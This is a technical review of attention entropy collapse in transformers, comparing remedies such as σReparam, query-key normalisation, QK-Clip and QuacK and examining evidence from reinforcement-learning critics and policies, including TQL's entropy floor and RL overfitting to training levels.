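During training, an attention head can collapse, giving nearly all of its weight to one or a few tokens because its logits have grown far apart. Zhai and colleagues diagnosed this problem in models trained on fixed datasets, and most tests of remedies have used such models too. The same mechanism should occur in reinforcement learning policies, since they use the same attention formula, but it is much less certain that the remedies help as much when models are trained on rewards.

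### How growing scores saturate attention

The logit between a query $q$ and a key $k$ depends on their lengths and on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$z = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Training can raise a logit by turning the query and key vectors towards each other or by lengthening them. The cosine of the angle between them cannot exceed 1, but the logit also scales with the product of their lengths, which has no limit. In a 64-dimensional head, two parallel vectors of length 8 give a logit of 8 after the standard division by √64. If both double in length, the logit rises to 32.

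Softmax weights depend on the differences between logits, which grow in proportion to the logits themselves. Suppose one of four tokens has a logit 2 higher than each of the others. It receives 71% of the weight, and the attention entropy is 0.92 nats. If the query and key vectors both double in length, the gap quadruples to 8, the token's weight rises to 99.9% and the entropy falls to 0.009 nats.

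The lengths tend to grow partly because a softmax weight approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the loss keeps falling as one token gains weight, the gradient keeps pushing that token's logit up. The push weakens as the weight nears 1, but Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so its steps can stay at their ordinary size.

Adam's updates can also have a large spectral norm, which is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Zhai and colleagues show that when signal and noise in the gradients are equally strong, an idealised Adam update to a square matrix with $w$ rows has a spectral norm of at least $\sqrt{w/2}$, before multiplication by the learning rate. This lower bound is 5.7 for 64 rows and 22.6 for 1,024, so a learning rate that is safe for a small matrix can be too high for a large one.

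Growth also feeds on itself. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, write the change in the table of logits $L$ after a small update as

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{Q(\Delta K)^\top + (\Delta Q)K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A given change in the keys alters the logits more when the query vectors are longer, and a change in the queries likewise has more effect when the key vectors are longer.

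The choice of optimiser affects how often this happens. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on a language model with about a trillion parameters, describes runaway logits as more common with Muon than with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. Muon is a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions. In a mid-sized test model trained with Muon, the largest logits soon passed 1,000. This happened in only a few heads, so an average over heads can hide it.

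Large logits make the loss surface uneven. With two tokens, the weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-s\delta})$, where $\delta$ is the first token's score minus the second's and $s$ is a scale factor. Multiplying $s$ by ten makes the weight change ten times as fast where the scores are equal and raises the maximum curvature a hundredfold, while the weight becomes almost flat everywhere else. A saturated head can therefore barely respond to most training signals, then change sharply when a small change makes two tokens' scores equal.

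When curvature is high, an update can overshoot the minimum and land further away than it started. For a loss of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $x$ with $(1-\eta\lambda)x$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 30$, each step doubles the distance from the minimum and flips its sign, so training diverges. The limit on curvature in this example is $2/\eta$, and Zhai and colleagues use about $38/\eta$ for AdamW. They call the largest curvature in any direction the sharpness.

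### A lower bound on attention entropy

The same team proved how low attention entropy can fall for weights and inputs of a given size. Let $X$ hold the token vectors, let $T$ be the number of tokens, and combine the spectral norms of the weights and inputs into

$$\sigma = \|W_K W_Q^\top\|_2 \, \|XX^\top\|_2$$

With $\beta = \exp\!\big(-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}\big)$, the entropy of every row of attention weights satisfies

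$$H_i \ge \ln\big(1+(T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}$$

For ten tokens, the maximum entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. When $\sigma = 1$, $\beta$ is 0.349 and the two terms are 1.42 and 0.80. The minimum entropy is their sum, 2.22 nats, so attention has to be almost even. The minimum falls to 1.20 at $\sigma = 3$, 0.28 at $\sigma = 5$ and about 0.003 at $\sigma = 10$.

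In the proof's worst case at $\sigma = 10$, one token has a logit of 9.49 and the other nine have −1.05, so that token gets 99.98% of the weight. Although small norms rule out collapse, large norms do not guarantee it, because the logits need not follow this pattern. If all ten keys were identical, for example, attention would be even whatever their length.

### Does collapse cause the instability?

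Zhai and colleagues at first found only a correlation between low attention entropy and unstable training. In translation, for example, one of three runs of an 18-layer model diverged. Its attention entropy collapsed, but it showed no vanishing gradients, the usual suspected cause of such failures in deep networks. But a network failing for another reason might also develop extreme logits, so the team tried to induce collapse directly.

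They trained a vision transformer on image classification for 100 epochs (passes through the dataset). At a chosen epoch, they cut the softmax temperature from 1 to 0.1, which immediately multiplied every logit by ten because the network divides its logits by the temperature.

When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, attention entropy in the first layer fell to nearly zero. The sharpness rose above the stability threshold and training became unstable. At epoch 50 the same cut caused a smaller drop in entropy, and the sharpness stayed below the threshold. The network recovered, though it ended with lower accuracy than one trained without the cut.

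The team also varied the size of the temperature change at epoch 10. Temperatures below about 0.15 destabilised training, while those between 0.16 and 1 did not. Raising the temperature to 100 reduced accuracy but did not cause instability, so the instability depends on the logits growing and not just on the change being abrupt.

This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that a sudden, large increase in logits can destabilise an otherwise healthy network early in training. It does not show that low entropy is the cause, because dividing the logits by 0.1 also multiplies the gradients that flow back through them to the queries and keys. It also does not show that collapse comes first in ordinary failures, where logits grow over many steps. Zhai and colleagues leave the causal question open.

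Very large gradients can also make training unstable. In experiments on self-supervised image models, such gradients in the early layers caused a failure separate from attention collapse. Freezing the layer that turns image patches into tokens protected against them, but some runs still later suffered attention collapse.

### Rank collapse

Researchers use a similar name, rank collapse, for a different failure in which all the tokens become alike. Repeated averaging can produce it. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 10, and each gives 60% of its weight to itself and 40% to the other. After one attention layer the values are 4 and 6, and after two they are 4.8 and 5.2. Without residual connections to restore the original values, a deep network soon has nothing left to distinguish. (The name refers to the table of token vectors, whose rank falls to one when all its rows are the same.)

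Rank collapse tends to make the gradients for queries and keys vanish, whereas entropy collapse tends to come with large gradients. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) describes rank collapse as a problem that a transformer's structure can cause before any training, and entropy collapse as one that develops later. But poor initialisation can also cause entropy collapse, which *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) traces to large initial query and key weights. According to *Mind the Gap* (2024), long inputs increase the risk of rank collapse, which could matter for policies that attend over hundreds of time steps.

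As *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (2024) points out, avoiding rank collapse requires tokens to stay different, while avoiding entropy collapse favours even mixing, which makes them more alike. Maximum attention entropy is therefore a poor target. Both collapses can also occur in the same layer. If every token puts all its weight on the same token, entropy is zero and the attention outputs are identical.

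Rank collapse also needs its own remedies. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) average each layer's logits with those of earlier layers, without limiting their size. In a 350-million-parameter language model, this kept tokens distinct where many had previously become almost identical. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 20.85 to 19.61.

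### Controlling the weights: σReparam

The entropy bound suggests keeping the spectral norms of the query and key weights under control. Zhai and colleagues do this with a method called σReparam, which replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

Here $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm of $W$, and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. Dividing by $\sigma(W)$ gives the matrix a spectral norm of 1, so $\gamma$ alone sets the effective norm. If an update raises $\sigma(W)$ from 50 to 60, the effective norm does not change. With a learning rate of 0.001, a typical Adam step changes $\gamma$ by about 0.001, however large the matrix is.

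The network can still learn large norms, but only gradually. Fixing the norm at 1 by removing the learned $\gamma$ kept training stable but gave only 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. σReparam reached 82.2%, slightly above the 81.8% of a well-tuned ordinary transformer.

σReparam also made training less sensitive to hyperparameters. An ordinary vision transformer diverged with seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. With σReparam and no layer normalisation, the model converged with all eight, at an average accuracy of 81.4%.

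Results in very deep translation models were more mixed. In the original transformer design, σReparam prevented all three runs of a 50-layer model from failing, but none of the three at 100 layers. With a method that rescales residual connections, two of three 100-layer runs failed. Adding σReparam stabilised all three, but their translations were somewhat worse than those from the one run that had succeeded without it.

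The extra training time depends on the model. Estimating the spectral norm requires two matrix-vector multiplications at each update. Speech-recognition training took no longer per step than with ordinary layer normalisation, but a translation model took 2,200 milliseconds per step instead of 1,700 to 1,800. After training, developers can store the rescaled matrix, so the finished model runs at normal speed.

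### Normalising queries and keys

Query-key normalisation acts on the vectors instead of the weights. It divides each query and key by its root mean square before taking their dot product:

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(g_q \odot \frac{q}{\text{RMS}(q)}\right)\cdot\left(g_k \odot \frac{k}{\text{RMS}(k)}\right), \qquad \text{RMS}(q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i^2}$$

The vectors $g_q$ and $g_k$ are learned gains, with one number per dimension. If they all equal 1, each normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, and the logit lies between $-\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{d}$. For a 64-dimensional head, the range is −8 to 8, however long the original vectors become.

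This limit is less strict than it looks. Doubling every gain on both sides extends the range to ±32. Even within ±8, one token's score can exceed the rest by 16, which is enough to concentrate almost all attention on that token. The method removes the easiest way for logits to become very large, but it doesn't prevent sharp attention.

It also seems to help in ordinary training. Grigorev (2026), in *IMU-1*, tested a version with a single learned gain in a small language model (70 million parameters). The training loss fell from 3.247 to 3.227, or by 0.63%, the largest improvement from any one of four changes to the architecture.

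Normalisation at first seemed impractical for some large language models. A model generating text usually stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by storing one short compressed vector per token instead, and it never rebuilds the full keys. Normalising a key appears to require the full key, so *Kimi K2* ruled out normalisation.

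Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, showed that this obstacle is only a matter of implementation. The learned gains are fixed after training, so the model can merge them into the query calculation. This leaves one number for each token and group of keys, $1/\text{RMS}(k)$, which the model stores and later multiplies by the logit. In tests with contexts of up to 256,000 tokens, this slowed generation by less than 2%.

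### Clipping the weights

The developers of Kimi K2 used a different method, QK-Clip, which intervenes only when a head's logits exceed a threshold $\tau$. During each training step, the program records the largest logit $S_{\max}$ in each head. After the optimiser has updated the weights, it computes

$$c = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}\right), \qquad W_Q \leftarrow \sqrt{c}\,W_Q, \qquad W_K \leftarrow \sqrt{c}\,W_K$$

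If the threshold is 100 and the largest logit is 400, $c$ is 0.25. Both matrices shrink by half, and the same inputs would now produce a logit of 100. Heads below the threshold stay as they are. (With latent attention some parts of the keys are shared between heads, so the team rescaled only the parts that belong to one head.)

The full Kimi K2 model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text without a sudden jump in loss. Its largest logits quickly reached the cap of 100, then fell to a lower, stable range after about 30% of training without further adjustment. This is strong evidence that clipping is practical, although the comparison without clipping used a smaller model.

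A logit cap of 100 does not guarantee that attention stays spread out. In the ten-token example above, a lead of about 10.5 was enough to bring the entropy down to 0.003 nats. The method also checks only the largest logit, so it would miss a head whose logits range from 5 down to −500. If QK-Clip stabilises training, it may do so by preventing extreme numbers and sudden changes rather than by keeping attention entropy high.

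Han and colleagues compared clipping with normalisation by training 400-million-parameter language models with latent attention on 100 billion tokens, keeping the data, architecture and optimiser schedule the same. The normalised model had a lower training loss throughout and did better on seven of eight tests, averaging 46.33% across all eight against 44.75% for the clipped model.

They also trained the models with a deliberately excessive learning rate. The clipped model diverged at step 884, while the normalised model kept improving. One explanation is that clipping corrects the weights only after an update has made the logits too large, while normalisation applies within every forward pass. The models were small by current standards, so the result does not show that normalisation would work better than clipping in a model the size of Kimi K2.

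### Limiting the change instead of the size

A head with large logits can still be stable if they hardly move. Anson and Aitchison therefore limit how much each update changes the logits, using a method called QuacK. It sets the learning rates of the query and key weights in each head to

$$\eta_Q = \rho\,\eta\,\frac{\|W_K^{\text{initial}}\|}{\|W_K\|}, \qquad \eta_K = \rho\,\eta\,\frac{\|W_Q^{\text{initial}}\|}{\|W_Q\|}$$

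where $\eta$ is the base learning rate and $\rho$ is a constant that the developer tunes. If a head's key matrix triples in size, its query matrix learns at a third of its initial rate. This offsets the amplification that makes logit growth feed on itself.

In tests on language models with about a billion parameters, QuacK remained stable at the highest learning rate and QK-Clip did not. Giving the queries and keys a lower fixed learning rate also restored stability, but the models ended with a higher loss. With standard attention, normalisation did slightly better than QuacK, but QuacK trained about 10% faster because it skipped the extra calculations.

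With latent attention, QuacK performed best among the methods that Anson and Aitchison considered usable. They excluded normalisation because of the problem that Han and colleagues have since solved, but it had a lower loss than QuacK here too, so the remaining arguments for QuacK are its speed and simplicity. The QuacK runs lasted only 5,000 steps, on one dataset and one basic architecture, so they provide little evidence about slow growth over a long training run.

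Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon*, give a more exact account of which changes matter. Adding 50 to every logit has no effect on softmax. What counts is the range of the changes, $R = \max_i \Delta z_i - \min_i \Delta z_i$, and the total share of attention that can move from some tokens to others is at most

$$\tanh(R/4)$$

If one logit rises by 1, another falls by 1 and the rest change by less, the range of the changes, $R$, is 2 and at most 46% of the attention can move. A range of 0.4 limits the movement to 10%. This bound implies a limit on how far an update may change the product of the query and key weights when the layer's inputs are held fixed.

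The bound applies to each update separately, so a head can still collapse through many small steps in the same direction. In the head that Anson and Aitchison monitored, however, limiting the changes also limited the largest logit.

### Evidence from policies

*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a system that learns to drive without copying human drivers. It compares normalisation with clipping, but in a part of the system that never learned from rewards, so the comparison does not test these remedies in reinforcement learning.

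The system has separately trained parts. DriveRL, a policy trained with PPO on rewards in simulation, receives exact information about the road and nearby vehicles. DriveVFM, a vision network, learned to reproduce the internal features of four existing image models. The final planner receives only camera images, which it processes with DriveVFM. It learned to copy the trajectories DriveRL chose.

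The logit figures come from DriveVFM. The researchers trained one version with no remedy, one with query-key normalisation and one with QK-Clip at a threshold of 1,000. They then checked how much each version's output features changed when they converted the network from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which take less memory and computation in a car.

| Training of DriveVFM | Largest logit | Mean absolute change in features | Cosine similarity of features |
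|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 308,320 | 0.109 | 0.893 |
| Query-key normalisation | 5,125 | 0.032 | 0.981 |
| QK-Clip | 995 | 0.004 | 0.999 |

Clipping also removed the jumps in training loss that occurred without it. The logit of 5,125 under normalisation is surprisingly high, because in a 64-dimensional head with all gains equal to 1, a dot product cannot exceed 64 even before the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The learned gains had probably grown well above 1, which would explain how the logits became so large even though normalisation limits vector lengths.

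Large logits cause particular problems at low precision. The usual 16-bit format cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Near 5,125 it can represent only every fourth whole number, so rounding can shift a logit by 2 and change the ratio between two attention weights more than sevenfold. Near 995 the representable numbers are 0.5 apart, and the largest rounding error in a logit changes the ratio by about 28%. How far this applies depends on whether the software stores the logits themselves in 16 bits, but the effect fits the pattern in the table.

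This result favours clipping, while the language-model comparison favoured normalisation. The two results are compatible because the first concerns rounding errors in a vision network and the second concerns how well language models learned. Neither result shows which method makes a better policy.

DriveRL would have been a more relevant test. In its attention layers, the agent's car attends to up to 96 road users and 256 map elements, and its developers trained it with Muon, the optimiser that Kimi K2's developers associate with exploding logits. It learned from a random start and averaged 93 out of 100 on a set of driving tests. The report includes no logit figures, so the logits may have stayed small, or they may have grown large without doing harm. With only three attention layers and 5.7 million parameters, DriveRL may also be too small to have the problem.

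The evidence from language agents is also indirect. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that one version of Muon stayed stable where larger AdamW learning rates were unreliable, but the advantage disappeared under a different convention for scaling the updates. Muon evidently does not have to destabilise reward-driven training. AMAGO is more directly relevant to attention collapse, but it combines changes to the normalisation and the activation functions, so its success cannot be credited to control of the logits alone. The next section describes work on critics that addresses attention entropy more directly.

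The remedies may behave differently under reward-driven training. Early mistakes can degrade the data a policy collects later, and saturated attention weights make recovery harder because they change little even when the data favour other inputs. Preventing early saturation could therefore help a policy more than a classifier. Key vectors may also grow because a misleading cue happens to predict reward. This is overfitting, and it can occur even when training is stable.

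PPO limits changes in action probabilities, but this limit does not cover QK-Clip, which rescales the query and key weights after the update. In the earlier four-token example, reducing the logits to a quarter would lower the leading token's attention weight from 99.9% to 71%, which could abruptly change the agent's behaviour. A cap applied from the start of training would usually make much smaller corrections. To measure how much this matters, experiments could train the same policy with and without each remedy, using enough seeds to detect occasional failures, and record every head's logits and entropy.

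## Does keeping attention spread out let larger value networks learn?

Keeping attention spread out let larger value networks learn in the most direct test so far. Dong and colleagues trained transformer critics with 0.4 to 26 million parameters, while critics for such tasks usually have about 1 million. Plain transformers did badly at the largest size. The team's method, Transformer Q-Learning (TQL), adds a loss that stops attention entropy from falling too low, and its results improved with size. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the attention itself.

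All the experiments used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without acting during training. Early mistakes therefore cannot make later training data worse. This removes one of the causes of instability described earlier, but the bootstrapped targets still change as the critic learns.

### How larger critics failed

The diagnosis comes mainly from cube-double, a group of five OGBench tasks in which a simulated robot arm has to move two cubes into place. OGBench is a benchmark that supplies recorded experience for training. The critic had two attention layers, and the team enlarged it by widening its vectors from 128 to 1,024 numbers.

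The plain transformer's success rate and attention entropy both fell as it grew, with success dropping from 46% to 6% in one case. Dong and colleagues plotted the value estimates, which varied smoothly in the smallest network but jumped and oscillated in the largest.

A jagged value function can easily mislead a policy, because the policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. If the critic wrongly gives a narrow range of movements a high value, training pulls the policy towards those movements. In offline training, the agent never tries them, so no new data corrects the estimate.

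The team averaged the attention weights over all heads in a layer before computing the entropy, so the collapse to near-zero entropy means that the heads had settled on the same few tokens. The largest network had 32 heads per layer. If each head had put all its weight on a different token, the entropy of the averaged weights would have been $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ nats.

The other four groups of tasks showed the same trend. The collapse was mildest in the two groups based on the puzzle Lights Out, where the plain transformer also improved slightly with size. This fits the team's explanation, but it is only a correlation across five groups.

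### A floor under attention entropy

TQL gives each layer $\ell$ a target entropy $\bar H$ and a learned coefficient $\alpha^\ell$. If $H^\ell$ is the mean entropy of the layer's tokens, the two added losses, averaged over the layers, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = -\,\text{mean}_\ell\big(\alpha^\ell H^\ell\big) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}} = \text{mean}_\ell\big(\alpha^\ell\,(H^\ell - \bar H)\big)$$

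The first loss trains the critic's weights, together with the usual squared error $\mathcal{L}_Q$ between the value estimate and its bootstrapped target. The first loss falls when entropy rises, so it rewards even attention, and $\alpha^\ell$ sets the size of the reward. The second loss trains only the coefficients. Suppose the target entropy is 3.0 nats and a layer's entropy is 1.0. The bracket is then −2, so raising $\alpha^\ell$ lowers the second loss, and the reward for even attention grows until the entropy recovers.

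The two updates have to be separate. Dong and colleagues also write the total loss as a single sum, $\mathcal{L}_Q + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$, but minimising this sum over both sets of parameters would not work, because the entropy terms cancel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}} = -\,\text{mean}_\ell\big(\alpha^\ell \bar H\big)$$

The right-hand side no longer contains $H^\ell$, so the critic would receive no signal about its attention. The coefficients would grow without limit, since larger values always make the sum smaller. The team's algorithm avoids this by holding the coefficients fixed while it updates the critic, then updating them using only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$.

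The target acts as a minimum for attention entropy. Each coefficient is the exponential of a learned number, so it is always positive and can only push entropy up. If a layer's entropy is 3.4 and its target is 3.0, the coefficient shrinks towards zero and the push fades, but the added losses never push entropy down to 3.0. Only $\mathcal{L}_Q$ can do that, if sharper attention improves the value estimates. The idea comes from *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), which used a learned coefficient in the same way to keep policy entropy above a minimum.

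The value token, whose final vector yields the estimate, has its own coefficient in each layer. A coefficient shared by all the tokens in a layer would barely respond if the value token's attention collapsed onto a single token. For example, *ACSAC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, lists 46 state variables and 5 action components for cube-triple, the version of the task with three cubes. TQL's critic therefore has 52 tokens on this task, including the value token. If the value token's entropy fell from 3.5 to 0, the mean over all 52 tokens would fall by only 0.07.

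Developers have to choose the target entropy. With 52 tokens, the maximum is $\ln 52 \approx 3.95$ nats. Dong and colleagues started from 80% of the maximum, or 3.16 nats, and searched within 0.5 nats on either side. For cube-triple, they chose 3.5 nats in the first layer and 3.0 in the second.

These targets are demanding. To reach an entropy of 3.5, a token can put at most about 25% of its attention on one token if it splits the rest equally among 51 others. For an entropy of 3.0, the limit is about 41%. Individual heads have more freedom because the entropy is calculated from their averaged attention. In the largest network, 32 fully collapsed heads could still meet the target of 3.0 if they chose different tokens. TQL therefore prevents the heads from all collapsing onto the same inputs, but does not guarantee that any single head spreads its attention.

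### Results on 25 tasks

The full evaluation covered five groups of five tasks, with three seeds per task. TQL's average success rate across all tasks was 43% higher, in relative terms, with 26 million parameters than with 0.4 million. The largest network succeeded in 40% of attempts, which suggests roughly 28% for the smallest.

Earlier methods lost an average of 10.6% over the same range of sizes, though on their project page Dong and colleagues give 10.6% as the largest loss. The plain transformer improved on some tasks up to 7 million parameters and then got worse at 26 million.

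The best earlier method was floq, whose critic starts from random noise and refines it into a value estimate over several steps. PAC (Perceiver Actor-Critic) uses a transformer. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Tasks | TQL | floq | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube-double | 67 | 41 | 30 |
| Scene (handling varied objects) | 61 | 59 | 51 |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 32 | 35 | 28 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 31 | 30 | 9 |
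| Cube-triple | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| All 25 tasks | 40 | 34 | 24 |

Nearly all of TQL's six-point lead over floq comes from cube-double, one of the five task groups. On the other 20 tasks, TQL averages about 33% and floq about 32%, so the lead is weak evidence of how TQL would do on a new kind of task. The lead is probably not due to chance, though. Dong and colleagues report both overall averages as ±7, but that is the typical spread between seeds on a single task. If the runs are independent, the spreads on individual tasks imply a standard error of about 1.5 points for the lead.

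PAC's scores may understate what it can do. The team reported results for every transformer method at 26 million parameters, but their scaling tests suggest that the earlier methods do best at smaller sizes.

### Is entropy control responsible?

Dong and colleagues trained variants of the largest network on cube-double to find out which parts of TQL matter. Without the entropy loss, performance dropped substantially. An entropy bonus with constant strength and no target worked better than no entropy control but much worse than TQL. Using a single coefficient for all layers and tokens also worked less well than TQL. In the last two variants, attention maps still showed some concentration on a few tokens.

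The team attributes the poor result of the fixed bonus to unstable training without a target. The softmax formula suggests another reason. The slope of the entropy with respect to the logit $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -w_j\,(\ln w_j + H)$$

When logits of 1, 0, 0 and 0 grow tenfold, as in the earlier example, the entropy slope for the leading token shrinks from −0.25 to −0.0014, so the same bonus has less than a hundredth of its former effect. A fixed bonus that can prevent a collapse may therefore be too weak to reverse one. TQL's coefficient keeps growing while entropy is below the target, which can make up for the weaker slope.

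The plain transformer in the scaling comparison lacks both TQL's entropy loss and its modality embeddings. These embeddings are two learned vectors, one added to every state token and the other to every action token, so that the network can tell the two kinds apart. Either change could explain the difference between the two scaling curves, and Dong and colleagues did not test the embeddings by themselves.

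The ablation partly resolves this. According to the paper's text, the variant without entropy control differs from TQL only in that loss, so it kept the embeddings and still did badly. This is less certain because the figure's caption calls the variant a transformer baseline, which elsewhere means the network without embeddings.

Another reason to expect little from the embeddings is that they do not let the network represent anything new, although they might make learning easier. Both networks add a learned position vector to each token, and a given position always holds the same variable. If $p_i$ is the vector for position $i$ and $e_s$ is the embedding for states, the plain network could learn $p_i + e_s$ as its vector for that position.

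Entropy control is therefore the most likely cause of the gain on cube-double at 26 million parameters. The evidence that it caused the 43% gain across all tasks is weaker, because the ablations covered only one group and one size. Tuning is a smaller concern, because the team searched for each group's entropy target with the 7-million-parameter network and used it at every size, which should not favour the largest network. However, they tuned the largest network's learning rate separately.

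Even if the entropy loss is responsible, it may work by smoothing the value function rather than by spreading attention out. Penalising low entropy also keeps the logits close together, which makes the critic's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. Other ways of smoothing the value function might then help too. Zhai's temperature experiment left a similar ambiguity. A further experiment could smooth a large critic without constraining its attention and test whether it does as well as TQL.

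Dong and colleagues also tested two remedies from the previous section, query-key normalisation and σReparam, and a transformer that combined several normalisation methods with a different activation function. All three raised entropy and success above the plain transformer's, though not consistently. They generally did worse than TQL, and attention still collapsed in some layers. The improvements are evidence that the remedies carry over to learning from rewards, at least for critics.

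The result does not seem to depend on the network's shape. With four layers instead of two and the same number of parameters, TQL reached 66% on cube-double, almost the same as before, while the plain transformer collapsed again.

### Transformer critics without entropy control

Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024), who developed PAC, had much better results with large networks. In *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, they trained networks with up to about 1 billion parameters on 132 control tasks. Performance improved with size in a regular way, much as it does in supervised learning. To stabilise learning, they needed only a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions, and they set no minimum on attention entropy.

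Several differences could explain why PAC then got worse with size in Dong's tests. Springenberg and colleagues trained one network on all the tasks, which gave it far more varied data than a single task gives a critic. Their policy and critic also shared most of the network, while Dong's version of PAC dropped the original policy training because it was unstable in this setting. Both used the same critic design, which condenses the input into a small set of learned vectors and then predicts probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number. So a transformer critic can grow very large without TQL's loss, given the right data and training method.

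No other group appears to have repeated the TQL experiments, but other work from 2026 shows that small transformer critics can also do well without entropy control. ACSAC's critic has two layers and a width of 128, like TQL's smallest network. It evaluates sequences of up to five actions, and the agent decides how many to carry out before choosing again. After offline training, ACSAC succeeded in 85% of attempts on cube-double, against TQL's 67%.

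Entropy control may still be useful, because ACSAC and TQL differ in much more than attention. ACSAC represents the whole state as one token, so with five actions its critic has only six tokens to attend to. It also learns from rewards over several steps at once, which reduces its reliance on bootstrapped estimates. Chen and colleagues did not run TQL themselves, but they tested a method with an ordinary feed-forward critic, which reached 67% on cube-double, the same as TQL with 26 million parameters. The training method can evidently matter as much as the size of the critic or the way it attends.

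A transformer critic does not help in every case, either. When Chen and colleagues put theirs into two existing methods on cube-triple, neither improved consistently. In *SEAR* (2026), by contrast, replacing the transformer critic with a feed-forward one lowered success. SEAR also evaluates sequences of actions, but it learns online, from data the agent collects during training.

### From critics to policies

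TQL's losses would be easy to add to a policy that uses attention, but Dong and colleagues applied them only to the critic. Forcing a policy that learns online to attend broadly could change how it explores, and offline experiments cannot show whether that would help.

Low attention entropy may also mean something different in a policy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) studies language models that learn to reason from rewards. It ranks the tokens in each answer by attention entropy and compares training on only the lowest fifth with training on only the highest. The low-entropy tokens were stable and the high-entropy tokens volatile. This doesn't contradict TQL, because the ranking compares tokens within one answer, while collapse is a fall in a whole layer's entropy during training. But low entropy at a particular token is a poor warning sign of instability.

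Whether spreading attention helps also depends on the inputs. OGBench's states are short lists of quantities such as joint angles and cube positions, most of which are relevant to the task. In a camera image, most regions may be background, and a high entropy floor would make the network attend to them anyway. Some researchers who want policies to work in new environments restrict attention to fewer inputs instead. Dong's tests measured success on the same tasks that the recorded data came from, so they do not show how spreading attention affects performance in new environments.

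Setting the floor is also a practical problem. The best value varied between environments, and the team advises tuning it for each new problem. If developers choose it by success rate, they have to run trained policies in the real environment, which is often what they hoped to avoid by learning offline.

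## How does an attention policy overfit?

A policy can earn a high return in its training environments without learning the rules of the task. For example, an agent trained on 200 levels of a platform game could learn to jump when an obstacle is close, or it could recognise each level by its background and repeat the moves that worked there. Both strategies earn the full reward in training, but only the first works on a new level.

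Misleading cues cause a milder version of the same problem. If the coin happens to be on an upper platform in most levels with a blue sky, an agent can do fairly well by climbing whenever the sky is blue. Any network can overfit in these ways, but in an attention policy a single token that carries the cue can also take nearly all the attention weight, which leaves little training signal for the other tokens.

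### Memorised levels

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, tested for memorisation by corrupting the reward. They divided the states of simple control tasks into three regions and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. Each starting state had its own fixed multipliers, so an agent could memorise them but not use them from other starting states. In Thrower, a task in which a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, agents that always began from the same starting state easily learned the random rewards. Agents trained from 100 starting states had too much to memorise and learned mainly from the true reward.

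Agents needed more starting states to avoid overfitting on harder tasks. Five were enough in the original Thrower, but when the scene contained five boxes and only one was rewarded, agents overfitted even with 100 starting states.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents can overfit even to thousands of training levels. In their game, CoinRun, the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, for 256 million steps each. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. An agent that got a new level in every episode, about 2 million in all, did best on the test levels.

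The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 were enough in MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles that vary less than the Procgen games. Procgen's usual training sets are deliberately too small to close the gap. Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 levels because generalisation only begins at around that number, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement.

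### Value estimates that depend on the level

Many agents compute the policy and the value estimate from the same features. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this encourages overfitting, because an accurate value estimate can require information that the policy should ignore.

They give the example of two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The opening screens differ only in their colours and background patterns, and the best move in both is to go right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first opening screen has a value of $10 \times 0.99^{24} \approx 7.9$ and the second about 6.1. The visible layout cannot explain this difference because the rest of the level is off the screen. To predict these values,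 the network has to recognise the level, for example by its black or blue background, and a policy that shares the network's features may come to depend on the background too.

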